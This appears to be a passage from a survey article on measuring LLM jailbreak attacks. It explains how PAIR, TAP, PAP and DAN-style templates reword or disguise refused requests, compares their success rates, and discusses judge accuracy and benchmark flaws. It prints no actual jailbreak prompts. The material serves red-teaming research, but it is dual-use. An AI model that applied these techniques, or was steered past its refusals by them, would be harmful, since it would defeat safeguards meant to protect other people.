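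Takemoto also tested a simpler method that has the target model repeatedly reword the question more mildly, from five different starting points. The program checks each reply to decide whether to stop, but the rewording step never receives the reply. This method succeeded on 81.0% of questions against GPT-3.5 and 85.4% against GPT-4, so it did at least as well as PAIR without using the refusals to guide its rewording. In this comparison, PAIR used the target model as its own attacker, which may have lowered its success rate.

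Sending the same request several times can still often succeed when the target's replies vary. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a 50% success rate for this method, or an apparent 100% if the judge only looks for refusal phrases. PAIR's usual experiments set the target's temperature to 0, which removes this source of success. An attacker using an ordinary chat service would benefit from the target's randomness as well as the attacker model's.

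These results suggest that PAIR works mainly by sending many different rewordings of a request, though feedback also helps in the second and third rounds against some targets. Very long streams add little. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, and only two jailbreaks, 11% of the total, came after the third round. After a few refusals, the attacker model tended to drift from the original request towards something the target would accept.

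The same pattern appears with much newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran PAIR against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with eight streams of depth 12, a much deeper search than the default. Successful attacks usually needed only one or two refinement steps.

Part of the problem may be that an attacker learns little from a refusal. Sabbaghi and colleagues built a method that ranks prompts by how likely the target model is to begin its reply agreeably, then has a language model explain why the better prompts scored higher. In the same test on Llama-2-7B, 37% of this method's jailbreaks came after the third round. Refinement can therefore keep working for longer when the attacker can measure partial progress. But this measure requires token probabilities, which an attacker with only query access doesn't have.

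### What TAP adds

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns PAIR's single line of rewrites into a branching search. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of every remaining prompt, four in the main experiments. To save queries, an evaluator model discards variations that are no longer requests for the original content before the rest are sent to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10. If none is a jailbreak, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round, up to a depth of ten. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no pruning. Its streams run independently, so it spends as many queries on an unpromising stream as on a promising one.

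Mehrotra and colleagues tested the additions separately on GPT-4-Turbo with 50 requests. The complete method succeeded on 84%, with an average of 22.5 queries per request. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate was 72%, and the average rose to 55.4 queries. PAIR succeeded on 44% in the same study, with an average of 47.1 queries.

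The off-topic check saves queries and also deals with the drift that Sabbaghi and colleagues later observed in PAIR. A prompt that has drifted to a harmless subject may get a friendly reply and a misleadingly good score. If enough such prompts survive, they can fill all ten places and displace every prompt still aimed at the original content. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest this explains why the success rate is lower without the check.

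TAP also shows that an attack can combine refinement and sampling rather than divide its query budget between them. It samples several rewrites at each step and uses their scores to choose which ones to refine. This requires a judge that can score partial progress, whereas PAIR can run with a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. The query counts include only messages to the target, so they omit TAP's calls to the attacker and evaluator models.

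### What a run costs

With Mixtral attacking Vicuna, PAIR took an average of 34 seconds to find a jailbreak and cost about $0.03 in model access fees. GCG took 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100, a processor built for data centres. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR used 366 megabytes of memory, compared with 72 gigabytes for GCG. An attacker can therefore run PAIR from an ordinary computer, though the 366 megabytes don't include memory on the remote machines that ran Mixtral and Vicuna.

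The difference in queries is even larger. PAIR's successful runs on Vicuna used ten queries on average, while GCG used around 256,000, from 500 rounds of 512 candidates each. GCG's queries go to a copy of the model on the attacker's own hardware, so no company can count them or block the attacker. A universal GCG suffix can also be reused for many requests, whereas PAIR has to start again for each one.

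PAIR's average of ten queries covers only the requests for which it succeeded. If each of the 12 failures used the full 90 queries, the average over all 100 requests was about 20, and failures accounted for more than half of the queries even against this easy target. PAIR needs far more queries per jailbreak against a target on which most requests fail.

Takemoto criticised PAIR for its elaborate instructions and long prompts. The attacker model also has to process the growing history of prompts and replies at every step, which uses many tokens. This hardly matters for one request, but it adds up in large tests. Franco's settings allow up to 96 queries per request, or about 750,000 for the full list of 7,826 requests. Franco ran TAP on the whole list against Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, but abandoned the PAIR test because of its cost.

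## How often do the two methods succeed?

In 2023, the best DAN-style templates got the leading chatbots to answer almost any question, and PAIR found a jailbreak for about half the requests tried on GPT-4. In a much larger test from 2026, PAIR succeeded on about one request in 13 against one Anthropic model and one in 21 against another. Fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play, worked on fewer than one attempt in 500. These studies used different requests, judges and search budgets, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much safer models have become.

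### Templates against the chatbots of 2023

The largest test of the early templates is now history, since it used models that developers have long since replaced. Shen and colleagues took 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy then prohibited, from malware to legal advice, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They left out child sexual abuse. From each of the 11 largest groups of templates, they chose the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two others at random. Each model then received every question five times with every template:

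$$13 \text{ scenarios} \times 30 \text{ questions} \times 5 \text{ repeats} \times 11 \text{ groups} \times 5 \text{ templates} = 107{,}250 \text{ attempts}.$$

An attempt counted as a success only if the reply answered the question. For example, if the question was how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, a reply that only defined the term counted as a failure. As a baseline, the researchers also put the same questions to each model without a template. The rates below are shares of attempts.

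| Model | No template | Average template | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly-7B | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The baselines are high because OpenAI's policy prohibited some things that the models did readily. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the plain questions about political lobbying and 80% of those about financial advice. A template makes little difference when the model would answer the question anyway, so most of the effect doesn't show up on these topics.

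The effect was much larger for the requests that GPT-3.5 usually refused. The model answered fewer than 15% of the plain questions in six of the 13 scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. Across those six, the average template raised the success rate from 9% to 60%. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%. Across the other seven scenarios, it rose only from 69% to 76%.

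Templates sometimes lowered the attacker's success rate. On political lobbying, the rate for GPT-3.5 fell from 96.7% to 89.6%. Shen and colleagues read the replies and found that some templates gave the model a character that didn't suit the question. In one case, GPT-3.5 refused to write campaign emails while playing a character devoted to sexual entertainment, but wrote them in full when asked without the template.

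The same problem is larger for PaLM 2. The average template raised the success rate on illegal activity from 12.7% to 49.3%, but lowered it by about 25 points on each of lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice and pornography. These changes nearly cancelled out, so PaLM 2's overall average rose by less than three points. On pornography, even the best template did worse than the plain question (53.3% against 69.3%).

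### The average template and the best one

Success rates also varied widely between templates. Of the 55 templates tested on GPT-3.5, 15 succeeded on more than 95% of attempts, and 37 (including those 15) on more than 80%. Since the overall average was 68.5%, the remaining 18 must have averaged less than 33%. That is below the 41% that GPT-3.5 answered with no template, so many of the weaker templates made the model less likely to answer.

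Five templates had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. Although these were the best of a large collection, luck can't explain much of their success, since each template had 1,950 attempts on each model. A user who copied a template at random could expect roughly the average success rate, but reading the comments or looking at the votes on Jailbreak Chat gave a fair chance of finding one close to the best.

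Popularity did not reliably predict a template's success, though. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 templates from outside the 11 largest groups on GPT-3.5. These had an average success rate of 64.4%, and 16 exceeded 95%. A developer that blocked only the famous templates would have missed many effective ones.

These averages are best read as describing hand-written jailbreak templates of the DAN type in 2023. None of them is the success rate of DAN in particular, because the original DAN and its close variants make up only one of the 11 groups.

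### PAIR's results from 2023 and 2024

In their 2024 revision, Chao and colleagues based their main results for PAIR on the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, using the default search with Mixtral as the attacker model and Llama Guard as the judge. They kept their 2023 results, on 50 requests from AdvBench, in an appendix. That search ran 20 streams to a depth of 3, for at most 60 queries, with Vicuna as the attacker. GPT-4 was the judge, and only its top score of 10 counted as a jailbreak.

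Mazeika and colleagues ran PAIR independently when they built HarmBench, using their own classifier as the judge. The last column of the table below gives their results on HarmBench's "standard" requests, which are self-contained and resemble those in the other two lists. All rates in the table are shares of requests.

| Target | JBB-Behaviors | AdvBench | Queries per success, AdvBench | HarmBench, standard |
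|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 100% | 11.9 | 63.5% |
| Gemini | 73% | – | – | 32.9% |
| PaLM 2 | – | 72% | 14.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 60% | 15.6 | 42.1–52.8% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 62% | 16.6 | 39.0–41.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 10% | 33.8 | 6.9% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 6% | 28.0 | 15.1% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 6% | 17.7 | 1.9% |

The ranges for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cover two versions of each. Chao and colleagues' 2024 revision heads the PaLM 2 column "Gemini", but the figures are identical to those headed "PaLM-2" in the 2023 version. The "Gemini" heading is probably a mistake, so the AdvBench result shouldn't count as a second test of Gemini.

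The three lists broadly agree on which models were vulnerable. Vicuna was the easiest target, the GPT models were jailbroken on roughly half of the requests, and Llama-2 and the two Claude models resisted almost all of them. Because two research teams' results agree, that ordering is fairly trustworthy. The exact percentages are less reliable, since Gemini's rate is more than twice as high on JBB-Behaviors as on HarmBench, and Vicuna's is about 25 points higher.

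Some differences in the table, such as GPT-3.5's 51% versus GPT-4's 48%, are too small to be meaningful with only 100 requests. PAIR might also succeed occasionally against Claude 2 despite scoring 0%. If its true success rate were 3%, 100 requests would still produce no successes about one time in 20. In the AdvBench test, the 6% for each Claude model is three successes in 50 requests.

Success rates can depend on the choice of requests, even within one benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues kept a smaller set of HarmBench requests for tuning attacks and a larger set for the final test. Against Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 36.3% of the smaller set and 50.3% of the larger one.

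The figures for queries per success again leave out the failed searches. On GPT-4, the 31 successful searches averaged about 16.6 queries each. If the 19 failed searches all ran to the limit of 60, PAIR used around 53 queries per jailbreak. On Claude 2, the same calculation gives about 960, although successful searches averaged fewer than 18. An attacker who cares about one particular request doesn't know in advance whether the search will succeed.

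### What a plain request would have achieved

Mazeika and colleagues also sent each request without disguise and with human-written jailbreak templates, so readers can use HarmBench to compare the two methods on the same requests with the same judge. The table below covers all text requests in the test set, including the copyright ones. The bottom row averages over all 29 language models and defended models in this part of the study.

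| Target | Plain request | Human templates | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 20.0% | 40.5% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | 67.8% | 66.5% | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 0.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 22.2% | 24.7% | 47.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 33.8% | 3.1% | 36.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 20.9% | 12.1% | 39.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 9.7% | 2.6% | 33.8% | 37.6% |
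| Claude 2 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.4% | 12.1% | 34.7% | 39.9% |
| Average | 25.5% | 27.6% | 41.0% | 45.4% |

On average, the templates raised the success rate by only two percentage points over the plain request. They doubled the rate on Vicuna but reduced it on seven of the eight commercial models. The largest drop was on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where a template cut the rate from 33.8% to 3.1%. Shen and colleagues found a similar drop on that version, to an average of 10.3%. By the end of 2023, pasting a typical public template into a commercial chatbot usually worked less well than making the request directly.

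The comparison with PAIR is somewhat unfair to templates. The template column averages over several templates per request, whereas PAIR's column gives the result of a search that could discard its failures. An attacker who tried every template and kept the best result would do better than that average. But this wouldn't help much on GPT-4 Turbo, where templates succeeded on only 2.6% of attempts.

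PAIR's success rates, like those of templates, should be compared with the rate for the plain request. Against the November version of GPT-3.5, PAIR succeeded on 36.3% of requests, but the plain request succeeded on 33.8%. Against GPT-4 Turbo, PAIR succeeded on 33.8% and the plain request on only 9.7%. PAIR therefore raised the success rate far more against GPT-4 Turbo, even though its own rate was slightly lower there.

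PAIR succeeded less often than the plain request on Zephyr, a lightly guarded open model. If a model would have answered the plain request, rewriting it can only lower the chance of success. The rewritten version may drift from the original content or lead the model to write a story that the judge doesn't accept as an answer.

A quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material, which also limits the overall success rates. PAIR averaged 7.7% on those requests, compared with 47.7% on standard requests and 60.8% on requests that come with supporting text, such as a voter's profile to use in a misleading email. Many models probably cannot reproduce a long copyrighted passage accurately, even when they don't refuse. An attack with an overall HarmBench rate of 50% can therefore have a much higher rate on the requests people usually associate with jailbreaks.

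TAP's advantage on GPT-4 Turbo is also smaller in the independent run. Mehrotra and colleagues reported success rates of 84% for TAP and 44% for PAIR, while Mazeika and colleagues found 43.4% and 41.5% on the standard requests. The PAIR results are close, so the large difference is in the TAP results. TAP's 40-point advantage evidently doesn't hold in every set-up, though the studies used different requests and judges, and TAP has more settings to get right.

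### Two Anthropic models in 2026

The most extensive recent test of PAIR is Franco's, run at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories, with 28 to 599 requests in each subcategory. The targets, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, received the prompts through an ordinary API. The attacker was an open model without safety restrictions, so its own refusals couldn't limit the attack.

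PAIR could use up to 96 queries per request. TAP searched to a depth of 3, wrote three variations of each prompt and kept at most four prompts per round. Franco also tested six static disguises from the public toolkit h4rm3l. These encode the request, apply a cipher to it, split it into pieces, put examples before it, present it as an encyclopedia article or wrap it in DAN-style role-play.

A quick automatic scorer guided the searches, and a panel of other models then checked every apparent success. In the first version of the study, two of three judges had to agree that the reply was harmful. Franco later enlarged the panel and required at least four votes out of five. The revised rates are:

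| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| Six static disguises, combined | 0.17% | 0.04% |

These figures are shares of requests for PAIR and TAP, but shares of attempts for the disguises. Franco tried all six disguises on every request, making 46,956 attempts per model.

DAN-style role-play has no separate success rate, but the totals limit how high it could be. The 0.17% rate on Opus 4.8 means about 80 successes. Even if role-play had produced all of them, it would have worked on only 1% of the 7,826 requests. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives about 0.2%. This is strong evidence that a well-known fixed template no longer works against these models. It is weaker evidence about templates that users have recently written and tested on the model in question, because the toolkit was public before either model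 came out and Anthropic could have trained against it.

The first version of the study also tested Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), in which a language model rewrites each request once using a persuasion technique, without feedback from the target. PAP succeeded on 3.67% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Fable 5. Its success rate against Opus 4.8 was about 20 times that of a fixed disguise. Some of PAIR's advantage over fixed disguises therefore probably comes from writing a new prompt for each request, before any refinement begins.

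PAIR also had many more chances, since it could send up to 96 prompts while a static disguise sent one. If every failed search used its full budget, PAIR sent about 1,200 prompts to Opus 4.8 for each jailbreak it found, compared with about 600 for the disguises. On Fable 5, PAIR sent about 1,900 prompts per jailbreak and the disguises about 2,500. An attacker with six disguises has nothing left to send after six refusals, but PAIR can keep writing new prompts.

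### What the partial runs leave out

Neither PAIR run covered the full list of requests. The run on Opus 4.8 reached 4,346 requests in 38 of the 55 subcategories and produced 333 confirmed jailbreaks. The run on Fable 5 reached 3,766 requests in 27 subcategories and produced 177. In the first version of the study, Franco explains that a fault in routing prompts to the target stopped the Fable 5 run early, and calls its result a lower bound. That is correct for the number of jailbreaks, but the percentage could have risen or fallen, depending on how the missing requests compared with the rest.

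The requests PAIR never tried were probably not typical. PAIR never reached the child-safety category on either model, and TAP had its highest success rates in that category, 27.6% on Opus 4.8 and 13.7% on Fable 5. Some of TAP's overall lead may therefore come from requests that PAIR didn't attempt.

Three categories allow a fairer comparison because PAIR covered them almost completely on both models. The rates below come from the first version, which used three judges, so they don't match the revised totals exactly.

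| Category | PAIR, Opus 4.8 | TAP, Opus 4.8 | PAIR, Fable 5 | TAP, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, harassment and hate speech | 7.2% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 16.6% | 11.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Across these categories, PAIR produced a total of 215 jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and TAP produced 237. On Fable 5, PAIR produced 102 and TAP produced 114. The two methods were close, although PAIR had the larger budget. With Franco's settings, a TAP search that starts from one prompt sends at most about 24 prompts to the target.

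PAIR's overall success rate was considerably lower on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8, but in these three categories the whole difference comes from cybersecurity, where PAIR found 120 jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and two on Fable 5. Anthropic had evidently made Fable 5 much harder to jailbreak for hacking requests. For hate speech and privacy combined, the results show no improvement against PAIR, which found 95 jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 100 on Fable 5.

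The next release, Fable 5.1, was no more resistant. Franco's revision added it without a PAIR run, and the panel confirmed 1,282 harmful replies from it. Fable 5 had given 620, even though it faced twice as many kinds of attack. A success rate therefore applies to one version of a model and can rise or fall with the next.

The new panel's stricter rule cut TAP's success rate on Opus 4.8 from 11.51% to 8.52% but barely changed PAIR's, which went from 7.98% to 7.66%. On Fable 5, PAIR's rate rose from 4.30% to 4.70% because the new panel accepted some replies that the old one had rejected. Differences of about one percentage point between attacks or models therefore mean little.

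Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a company may add to a finished product, and expects such measures to lower success rates in practice. But a real attacker could use a better attacker model or a larger budget. None of the examples quoted in the study worked as a plain request, so PAIR's rewriting mattered in those cases.

### Small open models remain easy targets

The low rates on Anthropic's models don't extend to language models in general. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crimes under United States law, tests PAIR on two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It reports an average harmfulness score instead of a success rate, on a scale where 1 means outright refusal. Under PAIR, both models averaged nearly 4.5, with high scores in every category of crime.

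TAP did much worse in that test. On Gemma-2B, its scores stayed close to the baseline in most categories, and on Llama-3.1-8B it was only moderately effective. The original TAP paper found the reverse on GPT-4 Turbo. Together with the near-tie in HarmBench and in Franco's shared categories, these results suggest that which method is stronger depends on the target, the settings and the attacker model.

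Maple and colleagues found success rates of 88% and 93% on two small models with only nine prompts per request, which also shows how easy such models are to jailbreak. PAIR had ten times as many prompts per request against Opus 4.8 and succeeded on less than 8%. The requests and judges were different, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap on their own.

A PAIR success rate also depends on which models serve as attacker and target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports a grid of success rates, one for each combination of attacker and target. Each rate is based on only the first 50 HarmBench requests, so neighbouring rates can easily differ by chance.

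### Figures that cannot be compared

Shen and colleagues found that the average template succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on GPT-4, which answered 44% of the same questions without a template. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests, counting a request as a success if a search of up to 90 queries found at least one working prompt. Because the two studies used different requests and measured success differently, these figures don't show that templates worked better. When Mazeika and colleagues tested both methods on the same requests, PAIR succeeded more than three times as often as templates on the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

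Comparisons across years can be just as misleading. PAIR succeeded on 0% of requests against Claude 2 in the main test by Chao and colleagues, and on 7.66% against Opus 4.8 in 2026. The 2026 search used an unrestricted attacker model, deeper streams and a far wider range of requests, any of which could have raised the rate, so the increase doesn't show that Anthropic's models became easier to jailbreak. Comparing GPT-4's 48% with the same 7.66% suggests a sixfold improvement, but that comparison has the same faults and also involves models from two different companies.

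Two studies can use the same name for an attack but test it differently. PAP had one attempt per request in Franco's study, while in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* it generates 25 versions of each request and needs only one to succeed. The scores in *LJ-Bench* can't be converted into success rates, because an average near 4.5 doesn't show how many replies a yes-or-no judge would accept.

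## What does a reported success rate measure?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often use rates that measure different things, like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Two rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable quantities and each procedure measures its quantity accurately. For PAIR and the DAN templates, the success rate depends on who judges the replies, how many tries the attacker gets, which requests are on the list and whether the answer has to be of any use.

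### How accurate are the judges?

Chao and colleagues tested six judges before choosing one for PAIR. They collected 100 prompts and replies based on AdvBench requests, about half of them jailbreaks, and had three experts label each one. The experts agreed 95% of the time, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. In the table, a false positive is a harmless reply that the judge labelled a jailbreak, and a miss is a jailbreak that it failed to detect.

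| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Phrase matching | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (a small language model) | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4's judgments came closest to the experts', but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard. They considered it worse to count a harmless reply as a jailbreak than to miss a real one, even though a strict judge lowers the success rate of every attack. Llama Guard is also an open model, so other researchers can repeat the experiments exactly. BERT had a lower false-positive rate and GPT-4-Turbo had the same one, so the paper isn't quite right to call Llama Guard's the lowest of the six. The choice still makes sense, because BERT missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks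 and GPT-4-Turbo isn't open.

These percentages come from very few replies. They imply that the sample had about 43 jailbreaks and 57 harmless replies, so Llama Guard made about four false positives and BERT about two.

PAIR's search method is another reason to worry about false positives. If the judge misses a jailbreak, PAIR keeps searching and may find another, but a false positive ends the search and is counted as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* considers a hypothetical judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies. With 50 attempts per request, this judge would report a success on about 39.5% of requests even if every reply was a failure.

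Llama Guard's 7% error rate evidently didn't ruin PAIR's results, even though each request gets up to 90 queries and so up to 90 chances for a false positive. PAIR's success rate against Claude 2 was 0%, which means Llama Guard correctly rejected around 9,000 replies. Its false positives probably come from replies that neither refuse nor help, and a model that refuses flatly produces few of those. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the kind of replies it judges, and a rate measured on one set may be badly wrong for another.

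Phrase matching, the clearest example, did slightly better than Llama Guard in the test above but was the worst of the nine judges that Souly, Lu and colleagues tested in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken) and used the median rating for each reply. The replies came from four models and 17 jailbreak methods, including translation into rare languages, which tends to produce nonsense that contains no refusal. On average, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did. The average score was 0.15 too high with the scoring instructions from the 2023 version of PAIR and only 0.01 too high with HarmBench's classifier.

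*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can change PAIR's success rate. The researchers ran a small version of PAIR, with at most nine replies per request, on 50 AdvBench requests. They then calculated the share of requests that succeeded according to each of three judges: phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions.

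| Target | Phrase matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 34% | 20% |

Llama-2 looks like the easiest of the three targets to jailbreak according to the classifier, but the hardest according to Qwen3-30B. The low success rate Qwen3-30B gives for Llama-2 fits the results in the previous section better. However, the researchers didn't systematically check Qwen3-30B's judgments against human judgments, and PAIR had already used the same model to guide its search.

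### What the 2026 panel threw out

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of Anthropic's models, used a five-model panel to check the successes that a quick scorer had flagged for PAIR. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of them on Opus 4.8 and 29.6% on Fable 5. The confirmed totals imply that the quick scorer flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 requests on Opus 4.8. Without the panel, Franco would have reported a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.66% on Opus 4.8, and about 16% instead of 4.70% on Fable 5.

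The panel confirmed a much larger share of the successes from other attacks on these two models, between 54% and 60% for both TAP and the one-shot persuasion attack, PAP. PAIR's larger number of tries gave the scorer more chances to make a mistake, but that can't fully explain the difference, because TAP also had many more tries than PAP and the panel confirmed nearly the same share of both attacks' successes on Opus 4.8.

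The quick scorer's mistakes may also have kept PAIR from finding real jailbreaks. On roughly 1,800 requests, PAIR stopped at a reply that the panel later rejected, and some of those searches would probably have found a real jailbreak if they had continued. The panel couldn't correct for this because it only saw replies that the scorer had flagged. The 7.66% figure might therefore have been higher with a better scorer.

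The panel members also disagreed with each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 20.0% of the flagged replies across the whole study, while GPT-6 Astra Pro accepted 66.5%. The number of votes required for a jailbreak therefore matters a great deal, as these rates for TAP and PAP combined show:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
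| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the rule used) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak under every rule. Opus 4.8 was the easiest if one or two votes were enough, but Fable 5.1 was the easiest under any stricter rule.

No one has checked the panel against human judges on a large scale, but Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's replies to PAP that all five members had called jailbreaks. About a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Most of these went on to provide what the attacker wanted, so a judge that saw only the beginning would have misclassified them.

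PAIR's original success rates may be inaccurate because Chao and colleagues limited the target's replies to 150 tokens, or about a paragraph. If allowed to continue, some replies that began with a refusal might have answered the request, and some that began agreeably might never have provided anything useful.

### One set of replies, several success rates

Suppose an attacker sends each of 100 requests 25 times, for a total of 2,500 attempts, and a perfect judge finds the following:

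| Number of requests | Successes in 25 attempts | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 15 | 8 | 120 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 |

The 260 successes in 2,500 attempts give a success rate of 10.4% per attempt. The same replies give a rate of 60% per request if one success in 25 attempts is enough ("best of 25"), but only 5% if most of the attempts have to succeed. An attacker who stopped after five attempts would succeed on about 26% of requests on average.

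An imperfect judge distorts the success rate per attempt and the best-of-25 success rate by different amounts. If it wrongly accepted 1% of failed attempts, the rate per attempt would rise only from 10.4% to 11.3%. The best-of-25 rate would rise from 60% to about 69%, because each of the 40% of requests that never succeeded would have 25 chances of a false positive.

As with PAIR's 90 queries, the best-of-25 rate depends on how successes are spread across requests, even if the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a model on 100 harmful requests at different temperatures. The average success rate for a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of success came to vary much more from request to request. A test that allows one attempt per request would miss most of that change.

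A fair comparison of two attacks has to give them similar budgets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared a fixed science-fiction template called DeepInception with the rewording method from Takemoto's paper on Vicuna. The template succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, and rewording succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When both methods were limited to five replies, the template's success rate rose to 66% and rewording's fell to 16%, so anyone who saw only the first comparison would have picked the wrong method for an attacker with five tries. The limit also cut rewording from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

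Studies also have to decide how to count attempts in which the target returns no text. In Franco's study, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the TAP and PAP attempts, but Fable 5 did so in only 56.1%. When empty replies counted as failures, TAP's success rate was 8.52% on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. Excluding them raises the rates to 10.13% and 9.74%, which makes the two models look almost equally vulnerable. The first pair of rates is more relevant to an attacker, who gains nothing from an empty reply, while the second shows how often TAP succeeds when the model responds.

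### The requests on the list

Souly and colleagues found problems in several popular lists of harmful requests. About 5% of the instructions in AdvBench ask how to make a bomb, so one weakness can count many times. Some requests on other lists can't be answered. For example, a question in Shen and colleagues' set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without naming any. Other requests aren't really forbidden, such as a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 readily answered.

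Removing duplicates helps only partly. Following Chao and colleagues, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* uses 50 AdvBench requests from a list that researchers had already cleaned of duplicates. Three of them still ask for explosives, and another three ask how to break into government databases. Each request accounts for two percentage points of the success rate, and similar requests are likely to succeed or fail together, so the list provides less independent evidence than its length suggests.

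To avoid these problems, Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests in six categories. They checked that leading models refused every request when asked directly, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes the replies easier to judge and safer to publish. It also means the list can't show whether a jailbreak would extract rare or highly specialised knowledge, which is what people worry about most.

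Even a carefully written list of requests has to give each topic some weight, and the overall success rate depends on those weights. Under the five-judge panel, PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of the cybersecurity requests that Franco tried on Opus 4.8, and these requests accounted for 134 of PAIR's 333 confirmed jailbreaks. Without them, PAIR's overall success rate would have been about 5.5% instead of 7.66%. Neither overall rate is more correct, but a company that offers a coding assistant has good reason to care more about the 18.5%.

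### Is the answer any use?

Other researchers had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and found that the full replies were mostly vague or incoherent. They designed the StrongREJECT scorer to give such replies little credit. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

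$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that avoids refusing but contains nothing specific or convincing therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal. On the 1,361 human-rated replies, the scorer's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.21 for PAIR's scoring instructions.

Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreak methods on three models. Most methods scored far below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them, but PAIR and PAP were among the few that worked well.

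"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that many jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. It applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o would not normally refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the model's exam score the most. A similar test with harmful requests, on a model trained not to refuse, gave the same result.

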